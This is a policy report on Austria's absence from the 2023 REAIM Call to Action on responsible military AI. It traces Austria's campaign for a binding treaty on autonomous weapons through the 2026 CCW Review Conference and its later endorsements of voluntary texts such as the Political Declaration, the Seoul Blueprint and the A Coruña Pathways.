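# Austria and the REAIM 2023 Call to Action on military AI

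## What the Call to Action says, and Austria's absence from the list of endorsers

Austria is not on the official list of governments that endorsed the REAIM Call to Action, a non-binding statement on the responsible military use of artificial intelligence (AI) from a summit in The Hague in February 2023. The Dutch government, which hosted the summit, published the list of 57 names. Austrian officials attended the summit and argued for their position, but no known official document shows that Austria joined the Call then or later.

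A government that endorses the Call publicly states its political support for the text but takes on no legal duty. News reports often speak of countries "signing" the Call, which makes it sound like a treaty. Unlike the Call, a treaty (in diplomatic language, a legally binding instrument) obliges the states that join it.

### The summit and its subject

REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is now a series of summits (The Hague 2023, Seoul 2024, A Coruña 2026). The Call to Action is the outcome document of the 2023 summit, held on 15 and 16 February. The Dutch ministers of foreign affairs and defence, Wopke Hoekstra and Kajsa Ollongren, organised that summit with South Korea as co-host. They reported the results to the lower house of the Dutch parliament in a letter of 23 June 2023, filed under the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023). They traced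 the idea to a parliamentary motion of April 2019 and counted about 2,000 participants from more than 100 countries, including 80 government delegations. The organisers did not invite Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier, and Ukraine did not attend, according to a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

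The hosts deliberately chose a broad subject. Boulanin writes in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, part of the 2024 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that for about a decade governments had discussed AI and security almost entirely through autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Military AI is much broader and includes software that analyses surveillance data, advises commanders, plans maintenance, manages personnel or helps with search and rescue. Much of this software never fires a weapon, though it may well influence a decision to fire.

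The distinction matters for Austria because states discuss the two subjects in different forums. They discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where decisions need consensus. A body of CCW states called the Group of Governmental Experts drafts possible rules, and in 2023 its members were still arguing over whether to aim for a binding instrument or voluntary measures. Hoekstra and Ollongren told parliament that the summit's scope was broader than the experts' mandate and that REAIM was not an alternative platform for formal consultation or decision-making on autonomous weapons.

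In the same letter they restated the Dutch position on those weapons, which was to ban internationally any system that no one can use in line with international law and to regulate the rest, both through the United Nations. This is a version of what diplomats call the two-tier approach, and Austria was campaigning for a treaty along similar lines, but the host government did not pursue that aim through the Call. The two tracks have remained separate since. The 2025 survey *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, lists the spread of the autonomous weapons talks from Geneva to New York separately from the UN secretary-general's first report on AI in the military domain.

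### The 25 paragraphs

The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* is four pages long. It has a short preamble, then sixteen paragraphs of shared views, and then nine paragraphs, mostly requests for others to act, under the heading "Our call to action".

The shared views are largely acknowledgements, and seven of the sixteen paragraphs open with "We recognise". Endorsers recognise that AI could reduce harm to civilians in armed conflict (paragraph 2), that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" its implications (3), and that different techniques in different military settings need their own risk assessment (7). According to paragraph 8, failing to adopt AI in time may bring a military disadvantage, while adopting it without enough research and testing may cause inadvertent harm. The paragraph does not rank these risks. Boulanin nonetheless reports that some participants,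 mainly from civil society, found the summit too focused on the military benefits of AI, and that some critics thought the Call described military AI in highly positive terms.

Two paragraphs deal directly with the human role in military AI. In paragraph 6, the endorsers commit to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when they use military AI. This establishes who should answer for a decision, but not how much a person must understand or influence what the system does. A commander could in principle be accountable for a weapon that picked its own target. In paragraph 12, the endorsers reiterate the importance of safeguards and human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities".

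The qualification in paragraph 12 can be read two ways. It may be a reason for stronger safeguards, since people under time pressure supervise machines badly, or it may allow less oversight when events move fast. A reporter at the summit took it as a caveat in Courthouse News' *Countries sign military AI pact at historic summit, but is it enough?*, and the wording does not rule that out. The word "control", which is central to Austria's position on autonomous weapons, does not appear in the Call to Action.

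Some of the more practical content is in paragraphs that get less attention. Paragraph 10 calls for data protection and data quality mechanisms, including for training data, from the early design phase onwards. Paragraph 13 states that military personnel should understand the systems they use well enough to know their limits, including biased data. Paragraphs 9, 11, 14, 15 and 16 concern cooperation between states, between governments and companies, and with developing countries in particular.

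The call itself begins at paragraph 17, where endorsers commit to continuing the global dialogue. They invite states to build knowledge through research and training (18) and to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles on responsible military AI (19). They encourage academics to do more research and propose practical solutions (21 and 22). They call on companies to share good practice, with an exception for national security and commercial secrets (23). They also invite "all stakeholders worldwide" to join (25) and set no closing date, so a government that did not join in February 2023 could still have joined later.

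The Call to Action commits its endorsers to little. They speak of their own future conduct in roughly three places: they will work to keep humans responsible (paragraph 6), strive to keep engaging with other stakeholders (11) and continue the dialogue (17). Elsewhere they recognise, stress, encourage, welcome or invite. The text does not prohibit any system or practice. Paragraph 19 sets no deadline or minimum content for a state's strategy. No one has to report on progress; the closest provision is paragraph 14, which promotes an optional exchange of good practices and lessons learnt.

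The document also never mentions autonomous weapons, and the word "weapon" does not occur in it. The Dutch ministers' letter lists AI in autonomous weapons, drone swarms and nuclear command and control among the topics of the summit's more than 45 break-out sessions, but none of these topics appears in the text of the Call to Action.

The Call drew immediate criticism. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, told Courthouse News that it had no enforcement mechanism and that its extra language made the path to a binding instrument less clear. According to Boulanin, other observers thought it went no further than the eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons that CCW states had adopted in 2019. The Dutch ministers defended the Call as an important first step. They wrote that they had wanted a broad global conversation and had got one that included both the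 United States and China, whose participation they considered essential for any effective regulation later.

These judgements are compatible. A text that both the United States and China could accept in early 2023 was likely to have little substance. Reluctance to take on an obligation can hardly explain Austria's absence from the list of endorsers, since the Call contains no obligations.

None of the Call's 25 paragraphs mentions a global commission on military AI, although Boulanin describes the creation of one as the Call's key element. The Government of the Netherlands announced the commission alongside the Call in its news release on the summit.

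### The 57 names

The Dutch government published the list of endorsers on a separate page, *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories*. According to the page, the listed countries underline the need to put responsible AI higher on the political agenda and to promote initiatives that help with this. The list includes the United States, China, France and the United Kingdom, as well as Iraq, Palestine, Rwanda, Yemen and Zimbabwe.

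Twenty-four of the 27 European Union members are also on the list of endorsers; Austria, Hungary and Ireland are not. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* lists all three as endorsers of the 2026 summit's outcome document. A Dutch note in the Council of the European Union's *Presentation of the first Global Summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2023) confirms that every EU foreign minister had been invited to the 2023 summit, so a missing invitation does not explain the three absences. The Austrian parliament received a copy of that note on 20 January 2023, and the Netherlands presented the summit to its EU partners at their foreign ministers' meeting three days later.

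Military neutrality alone does not explain the pattern of endorsements either. The *Außen- und Europapolitischer Bericht 2023* (2025), the annual foreign policy report of Austria's foreign ministry (BMEIA), groups Austria with Ireland, Malta and Switzerland as the neutral states among NATO's western European partners. Malta and Switzerland both endorsed the Call.

Ireland is a useful comparison because its government described its own record in some detail. In a parliamentary answer of December 2023, published by the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2023), the government said that Ireland had attended the summit in The Hague and had endorsed a different text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The United States leads that non-binding declaration and first issued it during the same summit. The Irish government did not claim to have endorsed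 the Call to Action, which matches the Dutch list.

Differing press figures caused part of the confusion over who endorsed the Call. On the closing day, Courthouse News reported that 60 countries had announced they were joining and that twenty others at the summit had not, for reasons that were not immediately clear. Reuters reported "more than 60". Within a month the figure had settled at 57. *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, a Geneva Centre for Security Policy analysis dated 13 March 2023, gave that number, which matches the official list. It also listed Austria among the states whose engagement with the REAIM agenda remained to be seen. In June the Dutch ministers wrote of more than 50 countries, and Boulanin counts 57 endorsers among the 80 participating countries.

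The early figure of 60 may have been a round number, or a provisional count from which a few governments then withdrew. No list of 60 names has surfaced, so there is no way to tell which. The later figures show that more than twenty governments sent delegations but did not endorse the Call to Action.

The technology site TechSpot wrongly reported that all attendees except Israel had signed. This may be one source of the belief that Austria signed, since anyone who knew Austria had attended the summit would have concluded that it did. Boulanin notes that India, Brazil and South Africa decided against endorsing. The Philippines is not on the list either, although it took part in the summit. *PH Calls for More Rules, Human Control at Military AI Summit* (2023), from the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs, records that undersecretary Carlos Sorreta spoke at the ministerial roundtable and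 called for stronger international rules and human control over AI.

Boulanin reports that some state representatives complained that a limited group of mainly Western states had drafted the text, that the final version reached them very late, and that the organisers listed states as endorsers unless they had opted out. If the organisers applied that procedure to every delegation, Austria's absence was deliberate, because someone on the Austrian side must have told them to leave the country off the list.

 

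Another reading is possible, because the opt-out detail comes from a single account, based partly on Boulanin's own observations as a participant, and the Dutch ministers described the process differently. They wrote that the text grew out of eighteen months of consultations with countries from all regions, and that governments then joined it. They added that some countries had "not yet" been able to join because of various considerations, and that the Netherlands would keep involving them. They did not name these countries, and the description fits about twenty other governments as well as it fits Austria.

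### Austria at the summit and afterwards

Austria did take part in REAIM, according to Alexander Schallenberg, its foreign minister at the time. In March 2023 the member of parliament Petra Bayr and colleagues asked what had become of the ban on autonomous weapons without human control that parliament had called for in 2021. Schallenberg (2023) replied in writing on 26 May 2023 (14216/AB) that the ministry had taken an active part in the conference in The Hague and in another a week later in San José, Costa Rica. At REAIM, he wrote, Austria had stressed the need for international regulation of autonomous weapons and for a broad global consensus on it, building on the work of the experts in Geneva and other UN bodies. He did not say who had spoken for Austria, or at what rank.

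Schallenberg's answer does not mention the Call to Action, which is some evidence that Austria had not endorsed it. Bayr and colleagues had asked specifically about the minister's support for initiatives on the problems AI creates, including in disarmament. He replied with a long list of working papers, joint statements and resolutions, and noted that Austria was one of 83 signatories to a 2022 political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas. An endorsement of the Call, then only three months old, would have been an obvious addition.

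The ministry's annual report for 2023 is weaker evidence. Its disarmament chapter covers autonomous weapons and Austria's UN resolution on them but mentions neither REAIM nor the Call. The chapter also omits Austria's attendance at the summit, which is certain, so the lack of any mention of an endorsement proves little. BMEIA's *Sitzung der Nationalen Kommission zur Umsetzung des Humanitären Völkerrechts* (2023), minutes from May 2023, records the Austrian view that the US-led declaration was no substitute for a normative approach in line with humanitarian law. Officials may have thought the same of the Call, but the minutes do not mention it.

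The Dutch ministers' letter of June 2023 links to the "current" list of endorsers, which suggests that the Dutch government meant to keep it up to date. No version that includes Austria has been found, nor has any Austrian statement announcing a later endorsement or explaining why the country stayed out.

In October 2025 the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), which runs the secretariat of the global commission, gave the number of endorsers as 58, one more than the list. It did not name the additional endorser, and the figure could reflect a late accession or a counting error. Nothing connects the additional endorser to Austria. In a submission to the UN earlier that year, Austria named three texts on military AI that it had endorsed, and the 2023 Call was not among them.

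## Austria's campaign for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons

Austria wants states to negotiate a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons. It was already campaigning for one in 2023, which is the most obvious explanation for its absence from that year's list. A government with that aim could have had reasons not to support a voluntary text on military AI. But other governments supported both, so it is harder to establish that Austria reasoned this way.

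### What the treaty would prohibit and regulate

Austria set out its version of the two-tier approach in a 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control, and those that select and attack people "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person". States could keep all other autonomous weapons under rules that ensure meaningful human control.

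The dignity ban does not depend on how accurate the weapon is. Supporters usually argue that a machine that kills someone because sensor readings match a profile treats that person as an object, even if the person was a lawful target. Austria's wording leaves the scope a little uncertain, because "in a manner that" may mean either that any machine selection of human targets violates dignity or that only some kinds do.

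Austria breaks meaningful human control into conditions that a commander could check. The people using a weapon need a functional understanding of it and an adequate assessment of where they will use it. These requirements imply limits on how long the weapon operates, over what area, how often it may attack and what types of target. In a hypothetical case, a weapon that searches for radar transmitters over open sea for half an hour might need few further limits, while one that looks for vehicles in a town for several days would be very hard to justify. Operators must also be able to judge the weapon's foreseeable effects on legal and moral grounds, and someone must keep reassessing the system, including its datasets, as it changes.

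Austria's position is far more specific than the Call to Action, whose endorsers commit only to keeping humans responsible and accountable. Austria holds that accountability depends on control, because the people who authorise force must be able to explain and predict its effects. Austria would also drop the word "lethal", which is in the official name of the Geneva talks, because humanitarian law protects civilians from injury as well as death.

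### Whether existing law is enough

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate civilian harm. Austria accepts that this law applies in full to autonomous weapons but considers it insufficiently developed for them. In April 2026, Alexander Kmentt, Austria's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, told a regional security meeting of Asian and Pacific states that the key principles of humanitarian law "were written for humans" and that the draft then before the Geneva experts set out how they apply in practice to autonomous warfare (Kmentt 2026, *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*).

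The proportionality rule needs more specific terms for autonomous weapons. It requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage, but does not specify how many hours in advance a person may make that judgement, or how much of it a person may leave to software. Austria adds that police forces and armed groups may use these weapons outside armed conflict, where human rights law and criminal law matter more, and it wants a treaty to take account of both.

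Russia made the opposing case in September 2026, at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's Review Conference, where member states periodically decide on future work. According to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate said that humanitarian law fully applied to weapons that use AI and that there were no convincing arguments for further restrictions or prohibitions. The delegate also said that autonomous weapons had large advantages and could reduce harm. The delegate considered human control important for obeying the law, but said each state should decide on its forms and methods.

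The two governments therefore agree that the law applies and that humans should be in control, but they disagree about who decides what control requires. Austria warned the same meeting that many different national approaches and interpretations could undermine international law, and leaving the decision to each state would produce that variety.

Russia's argument has some merit against one part of the Austrian proposal. Austria holds that weapons with unpredictable or uncontrollable effects would violate humanitarian law, so a treaty banning them might add little new law. It could still specify which systems belong in that class, which would help because governments tend to judge their own weapons leniently. The dignity ban and the limits on time, area and targets are harder to find in existing law. On those points, the dispute is about whether states should accept new obligations.

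### The campaign from 2021 to 2025

The Austrian parliament called in 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons without human control. In 2022, 70 states supported a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the UN, which Kmentt describes as the forerunner of Austria's later resolutions. The REAIM summit in The Hague and the Costa Rican conference both took place in February 2023. In March, Austria submitted a working paper on its position to the Group of Governmental Experts. Austria's non-endorsement of the Call, which may not have been a deliberate decision, came during a busy few months for the campaign.

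In autumn 2023, Austria and ten other states tabled the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. It stressed the urgent need to address the challenges these weapons raise and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/241 in December, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. In October, the secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had jointly urged states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026. Austria endorsed that date as appropriate and warned against further delay.

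On 17 April 2024 the Austrian parliament adopted an all-party motion, 3923/A(E), that urged the government to keep working for the negotiation and adoption of a treaty. Twelve days later the government opened a conference in Vienna called "Humanity at the Crossroads". By Austria's count, more than 1,000 people attended, including delegates from 144 states, making it the largest global gathering on autonomous weapons up to then. Computer Weekly reported that Schallenberg, the foreign minister, called these weapons this generation's "Oppenheimer moment". Ministers at the conference also warned that the most powerful states lacked the political will to act.

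The conference could not adopt rules, but it produced a chair's summary that Austria forwarded to the secretary-general. According to *Vienna Conference*, an account by the British weapons-law organisation Article 36, the conference was valuable because it moved the debate forward outside the CCW, whose own discussions were in political deadlock.

The General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/62 in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The resolution provided for informal consultations open to all UN members. Kmentt gives two reasons for holding consultations through the Assembly. Many states, particularly in Asia, do not belong to the CCW or cannot afford to follow its meetings, although cheap autonomous weapons may well reach them. The Geneva experts also concentrate on humanitarian law, so they pay little attention to proliferation, escalation and human rights.

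The 2025 resolution came closest to asking for a treaty, calling on CCW states to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reports that 156 states supported the resolution. That was the vote in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and votes before the full Assembly, so the figure is not directly comparable with the earlier two. In its statement to the committee that year, Austria again described a legal framework with clear red lines as a priority.

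### What one state can block

After three resolutions, the drafting was still taking place in Geneva under the CCW, which works by consensus, so in practice a decision passes only if no state objects. Any participating government, including those developing autonomous weapons, can therefore block a mandate to negotiate a protocol.

The consensus rule affects wording long before anyone blocks a final decision. The experts' 2023 mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, read the full sentence aloud at the UN consultations and called it a carefully crafted formula, according to Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Because the formula did not specify whether the instrument would be a treaty or something voluntary, supporters and opponents of a treaty could each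 expect the outcome they preferred.

In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the chair's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Despite this growing support, a single objection could still have blocked negotiations.

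The General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution. But its disarmament resolutions do not bind governments, and it cannot give the CCW a mandate or change how the CCW makes decisions. Its votes can show how few states object, and its discussions can include states absent from the CCW talks in Geneva.

The Assembly can also start its own treaty negotiations, as it did in December 2016 for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which Kmentt helped create. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would bind only the states that joined. The chair, In den Bosch, warned in March 2026 that without agreement in the CCW, some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty elsewhere (Al-Monitor, 2026). Austria had so far used its resolutions to push the CCW forward, and it went into the Review Conference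 still asking for a CCW protocol.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group finished its work on 4 September 2026 with a report that all its members accepted. Austria was only partly satisfied, and its delegate told the preparatory meeting that the result was well below expectations because a few delegations had made deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. The delegate argued that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing and that the agreed elements should now be the basis for negotiating a protocol.

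In October Austria turned this into a formal proposal with Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Under the proposal, an expert group would negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol the same year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The proposal listed no prohibitions and would have had the negotiators build on the elements from September.

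Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiation a year in 2027 and 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) also reports that 163 countries voted for a new UN resolution on 29 October.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Diplomats had expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations such as the European Union speak (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*), and Russia did block the agenda on the first day.

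*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. A clear majority initially backed Schialer's plan for a protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline like the one Austria's group had proposed. By Thursday evening, other delegations had put square brackets, which mark disputed text, around all the operative parts. One alternative replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". Another passage suggested that the new text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only where necessary. This brought the old argument about whether existing law is adequate into the mandate.

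Supporters of a treaty made concessions through Friday night. The proposed protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Under a draft from around two in the morning, states would only negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were gone by half past three. States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding.

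Løvold plainly wants a treaty, and parts of this account of closed meetings rely on what delegates reportedly told people in the corridors. The specific objections it describes from the final hours are Russian, and it gives less detail on what the United States did, although the headline blames both. The main result is not in doubt, since *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also reports that the 128 states parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

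The new mandate formally goes further than the 2023 one, since the experts are now to produce an instrument and not just elements of one. But any state can still prevent that instrument from becoming a protocol. The target of concluding a treaty by 2026, which Austria had supported, can no longer be met.

Løvold does not describe what Austria's delegates said in private. Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, afterwards called the result disappointing and out of step with the urgency of the problem. She said Austria had fought for a stronger negotiating position and would continue its efforts, according to a news agency report published by Al Bayan as *النمسا تطالب بقواعد واضحة لأسلحة الذكاء الاصطناعي والروبوتات القاتلة* (2026).

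Support in Vienna held after the setback. On 30 November the foreign affairs committee of the National Council, the lower house of parliament, unanimously adopted a motion from the three governing parties. In it, the parties ask the foreign minister to keep working for a binding ban on autonomous weapons without human control over critical functions, a legal framework for other autonomous weapons, and a common EU position.

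The parties disagreed only about whether Austria should also ban fully autonomous weapons in its own law, which it has not yet done. The Greens wanted a national ban. Gudrun Kugler of the conservative People's Party said there were concerns about Austria acting alone. David Stögmüller of the Greens replied that the country needed such a law to be credible abroad, and blamed the resistance on a single section of the defence ministry, according to a parliamentary press release, APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026).

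### Whether the campaign explains the missing endorsement

The Dutch government collected endorsements in February 2023, after Austria's joint statement but before its working paper and UN resolution. At that point, Austrian diplomats could reasonably have worried that a voluntary text with American and Chinese support would let governments claim they had dealt with the problem.

In May 2023, Ambassador Kmentt told Austria's national commission on humanitarian law that the Political Declaration was no substitute for a normative approach. This is the closest the minutes of that meeting come to explaining why Austria did not endorse the REAIM Call to Action, but the remark concerned a different document. It is also a weak explanation, because a government can support a voluntary text it considers inadequate, and Austria later endorsed the Political Declaration. In 2024, Austria told the UN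 secretary-general that the REAIM and Political Declaration processes offered "complementary and valuable paths" to understanding military AI, though its view may have softened over the intervening year.

Austria's allies provide another test of the explanation. Kmentt names eleven states behind the 2023 resolution: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Switzerland. Only Belgium and Switzerland are listed as endorsers of the Call.

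Two endorsements among the eleven states is low compared with the summit's participants, but not compared with the whole UN membership. Some 80 governments took part and 57 endorsed, so if all eleven had attended and endorsed at the same rate, about eight would be on the list. At the rate for all 193 UN members, the expected number is closer to three. Austria, Ireland and the Philippines certainly attended, and Brazil decided not to endorse, but it is unclear whether several of the others attended, so the pattern is only suggestive.

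The individual cases also point in different directions. The Philippine appeal at the summit for stronger rules fits the view that its government found the Call too weak. But Ireland endorsed the equally voluntary Political Declaration, so a general objection to non-binding texts cannot be its reason for not endorsing the Call. Belgium and Switzerland supported both the Call and stronger rules. In a sense, so did the Netherlands, which issued the Call while supporting a two-tier approach to autonomous weapons at the UN.

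A government could therefore want a treaty and still endorse the call to action. Austria's support for a treaty may still have decided the matter, particularly if its officials received the final text as late as some delegations complained they did. However, Austria would also be missing from the list of endorsing states if a ministry had run out of time to clear the wording, and no Austrian statement has been found that gives either reason.

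## Austria's endorsements after 2023 and how they fit the treaty campaign

Austria had endorsed a voluntary text on military AI by November 2023, nine months after the summit in The Hague. It has endorsed three more since, while campaigning for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Austrian officials see no conflict in this. They treat military AI in general and autonomous weapons as separate subjects, and they expect work on the first to help with the second. Campaign groups that want the same treaty are more hostile to voluntary texts, which they consider too weak or even an obstacle.

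### The four texts

The November text was the Political Declaration, which the United States reissued that autumn with slightly altered wording, according to Klare (2024) in *Diplomatic Debate Over Autonomous Weapons Heats Up*. The United States named Austria as one of 45 fellow endorsers in the State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). The website of Joint Base San Antonio, a US military base, dates that statement to 13 November. Hungary and Ireland, the other two EU members missing from the Dutch list, are also among the 45.

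The Declaration lists ten measures that endorsers should take, such as giving each system a well-defined use, testing it throughout its life, making it auditable and having senior officials review the most consequential applications. The measures apply to far more than weapons. Even payroll, accounting and recruitment software falls within the Declaration's definition, according to *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy.

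Austria also took on some of the work that followed its endorsement. Endorsing states held their first plenary in March 2024 and planned three working groups. The law firm Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) lists Austria among the five countries that were to chair them, with Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. In its 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, Austria said that it was co-chairing the oversight group with Germany and that the two countries had been helping endorsing states share best practices.

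The same submission is the evidence that Austria endorsed two further documents. The first is the Blueprint for Action from the Seoul summit of 9 and 10 September 2024. Sixty-one states supported it, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), which does not name them. China was not one of them, as Lee reported for Reuters in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. The second is the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI enabled Weapon Systems, from the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Twenty-seven countries endorsed it, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Responsible Military Use of New and Emerging Technologies* (2025).

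Austria gave no dates for these endorsements, but it must have joined both texts before the UN consultations of 12 and 13 May 2025, because its submission refers to those consultations as still to come.

Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026 (Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI*, 2026). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that 35 of the 85 countries present had endorsed the summit's outcome document, the Pathways to Action, by the close, and that the United States and China had opted out. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also counts 35 endorsers but puts attendance at 80. Several delegates blamed the hesitation on tensions between the United States and its European allies. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said some governments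 were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document.

By July 2026 the list kept by the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs had grown to 45 governments, including Austria. The ministry does not date the endorsements, and no list of the original 35 has been found, so Austria may have joined at the summit or in the five months after it. Judging by the numbers alone, the summit is more likely, because about three-quarters of the governments on the list joined there.

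Fewer states endorsed the Pathways in Spain than endorsed the Call to Action in the Netherlands in 2023, but they included more of Austria's partners. Of the eleven states behind the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons, two endorsed the Call to Action and five endorsed the Pathways: Austria, Belgium, Ireland, the Philippines and Switzerland. The numbers are small, but some of the treaty's main supporters evidently became more willing to endorse a REAIM text even as the United States and China dropped out.

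### Whether the wording moved towards Austria's position

The later texts might have been easier for Austria to accept than the Call, and the Seoul text probably was on human control. The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) called for "appropriate human involvement", including measures "that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force". It also called for human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. This is much closer to Austria's language than the Call, which does not mention control. However, "appropriate" lets each state decide how much control is enough, and Austria wants a treaty partly to prevent that.

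The A Coruña text, the Pathways, was a partial retreat. It says that software which advises commanders should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". It also lists what should determine the degree of human involvement: the operational context, the system's function and technical characteristics, the operators' training and fatigue, and the risks and benefits. An official could apply this list to a particular system, which makes it more practical than anything in the Call. But the list sets no minimum level of human involvement, and the text drops the phrases "human control" and "use of force" as well as the passage on nuclear weapons.

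The Call never mentions autonomous weapons. The Blueprint lists "AI-enabled weapons" first among the applications that may deserve particular policy attention, and refers to the Geneva expert group and to resolution 78/241, which Austria brought to the General Assembly in 2023. The Pathways mention the Geneva group again and cite two General Assembly resolutions on military AI adopted since the Seoul summit, but neither of the resolutions on autonomous weapons that the Assembly took up in the same period. Neither the Blueprint nor the Pathways contains a prohibition.

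All three documents refer to international law but differ in the details. The Call links military AI to "international legal obligations", a phrase that IET's *global summit calls for responsible use of ai in the military* quoted at the time. The Blueprint names the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law, and encourages states to develop procedures for legal review. The Pathways go further by calling on states to carry out legal reviews of weapons that use AI and to avoid "accountability gaps", where no person can answer for what a system did.

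Austria shares that concern about accountability but has a reservation about legal reviews. At UN consultations in New York in May 2025, Austria (2025) argued that a review's effectiveness is limited by how specific its rules are. A lawyer reviewing a weapon that will search a wide area for targets for days has to ask whether it can comply with humanitarian law, but has no agreed limit on time or area to test it against. Austria wants such limits, and none of the REAIM texts contains one.

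The Blueprint added little to the Call on follow-up, since both commit endorsers mainly to more dialogue. The Pathways are more practical, recommending audit trails, incident reporting, a national focal point such as a chief responsible AI officer, and voluntary exchanges of national policies and review methods. States do not have to report on any of this. The only paragraph addressed to future summit hosts recommends that they strengthen links with industry.

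The Seoul text therefore came closer to Austria's position on control and autonomous weapons. The A Coruña text is stronger on accountability and practical steps, but weaker on the two subjects Austria cares about most. Improved wording is a poor explanation for the endorsements as a group, because Austria joined the Political Declaration before either text existed and joined the Pathways after the phrases closest to its own had disappeared. In 2025, Austria gave the UN a more general reason, saying that military AI develops quickly and challenges every state, so forums for exchanging experience and best practices are "highly relevant".

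### Shared norms for military AI, a treaty for autonomous weapons

Austria wrote its 2025 submission in reply to the General Assembly, which had asked in resolution 79/239 for governments' views on military AI, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Austria's separation of the two subjects therefore partly reflects the Assembly's request, though Austria clearly agrees with separating them.

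Most of the submission concerns uses of AI other than selecting targets. Austria discussed cyberattacks, disinformation, the spread of weapons, arms control and decisions in a crisis, and in most of these areas it saw AI helping both those creating a threat and those countering it. For example, language models could help someone build a weapon or modify a pathogen, while pattern recognition could uncover the funding for an illicit weapons programme. AI could also make it easier to verify that states comply with arms control agreements, but misunderstandings about its use could escalate a conflict.

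A ban would be a poor fit for such a mixed collection. Austria hoped instead for "internationally agreed norms and standards" to emerge from the various forums. It also suggested that the risk-based approach of the EU's AI Act, which does not apply to military systems, might be a useful guide. On autonomous weapons, it only restated its demand for a legally binding instrument and pointed to the work under way in Geneva and New York.

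At the consultations in May 2025, Austria said it supported the Political Declaration, REAIM and the regional conferences because all of them "contribute to creating momentum for the regulation of AWS" (autonomous weapons systems). In the same remarks, it insisted that only a legally binding instrument could deal with the concerns these weapons raise. On this view, voluntary texts are useful because they lead governments towards a treaty.

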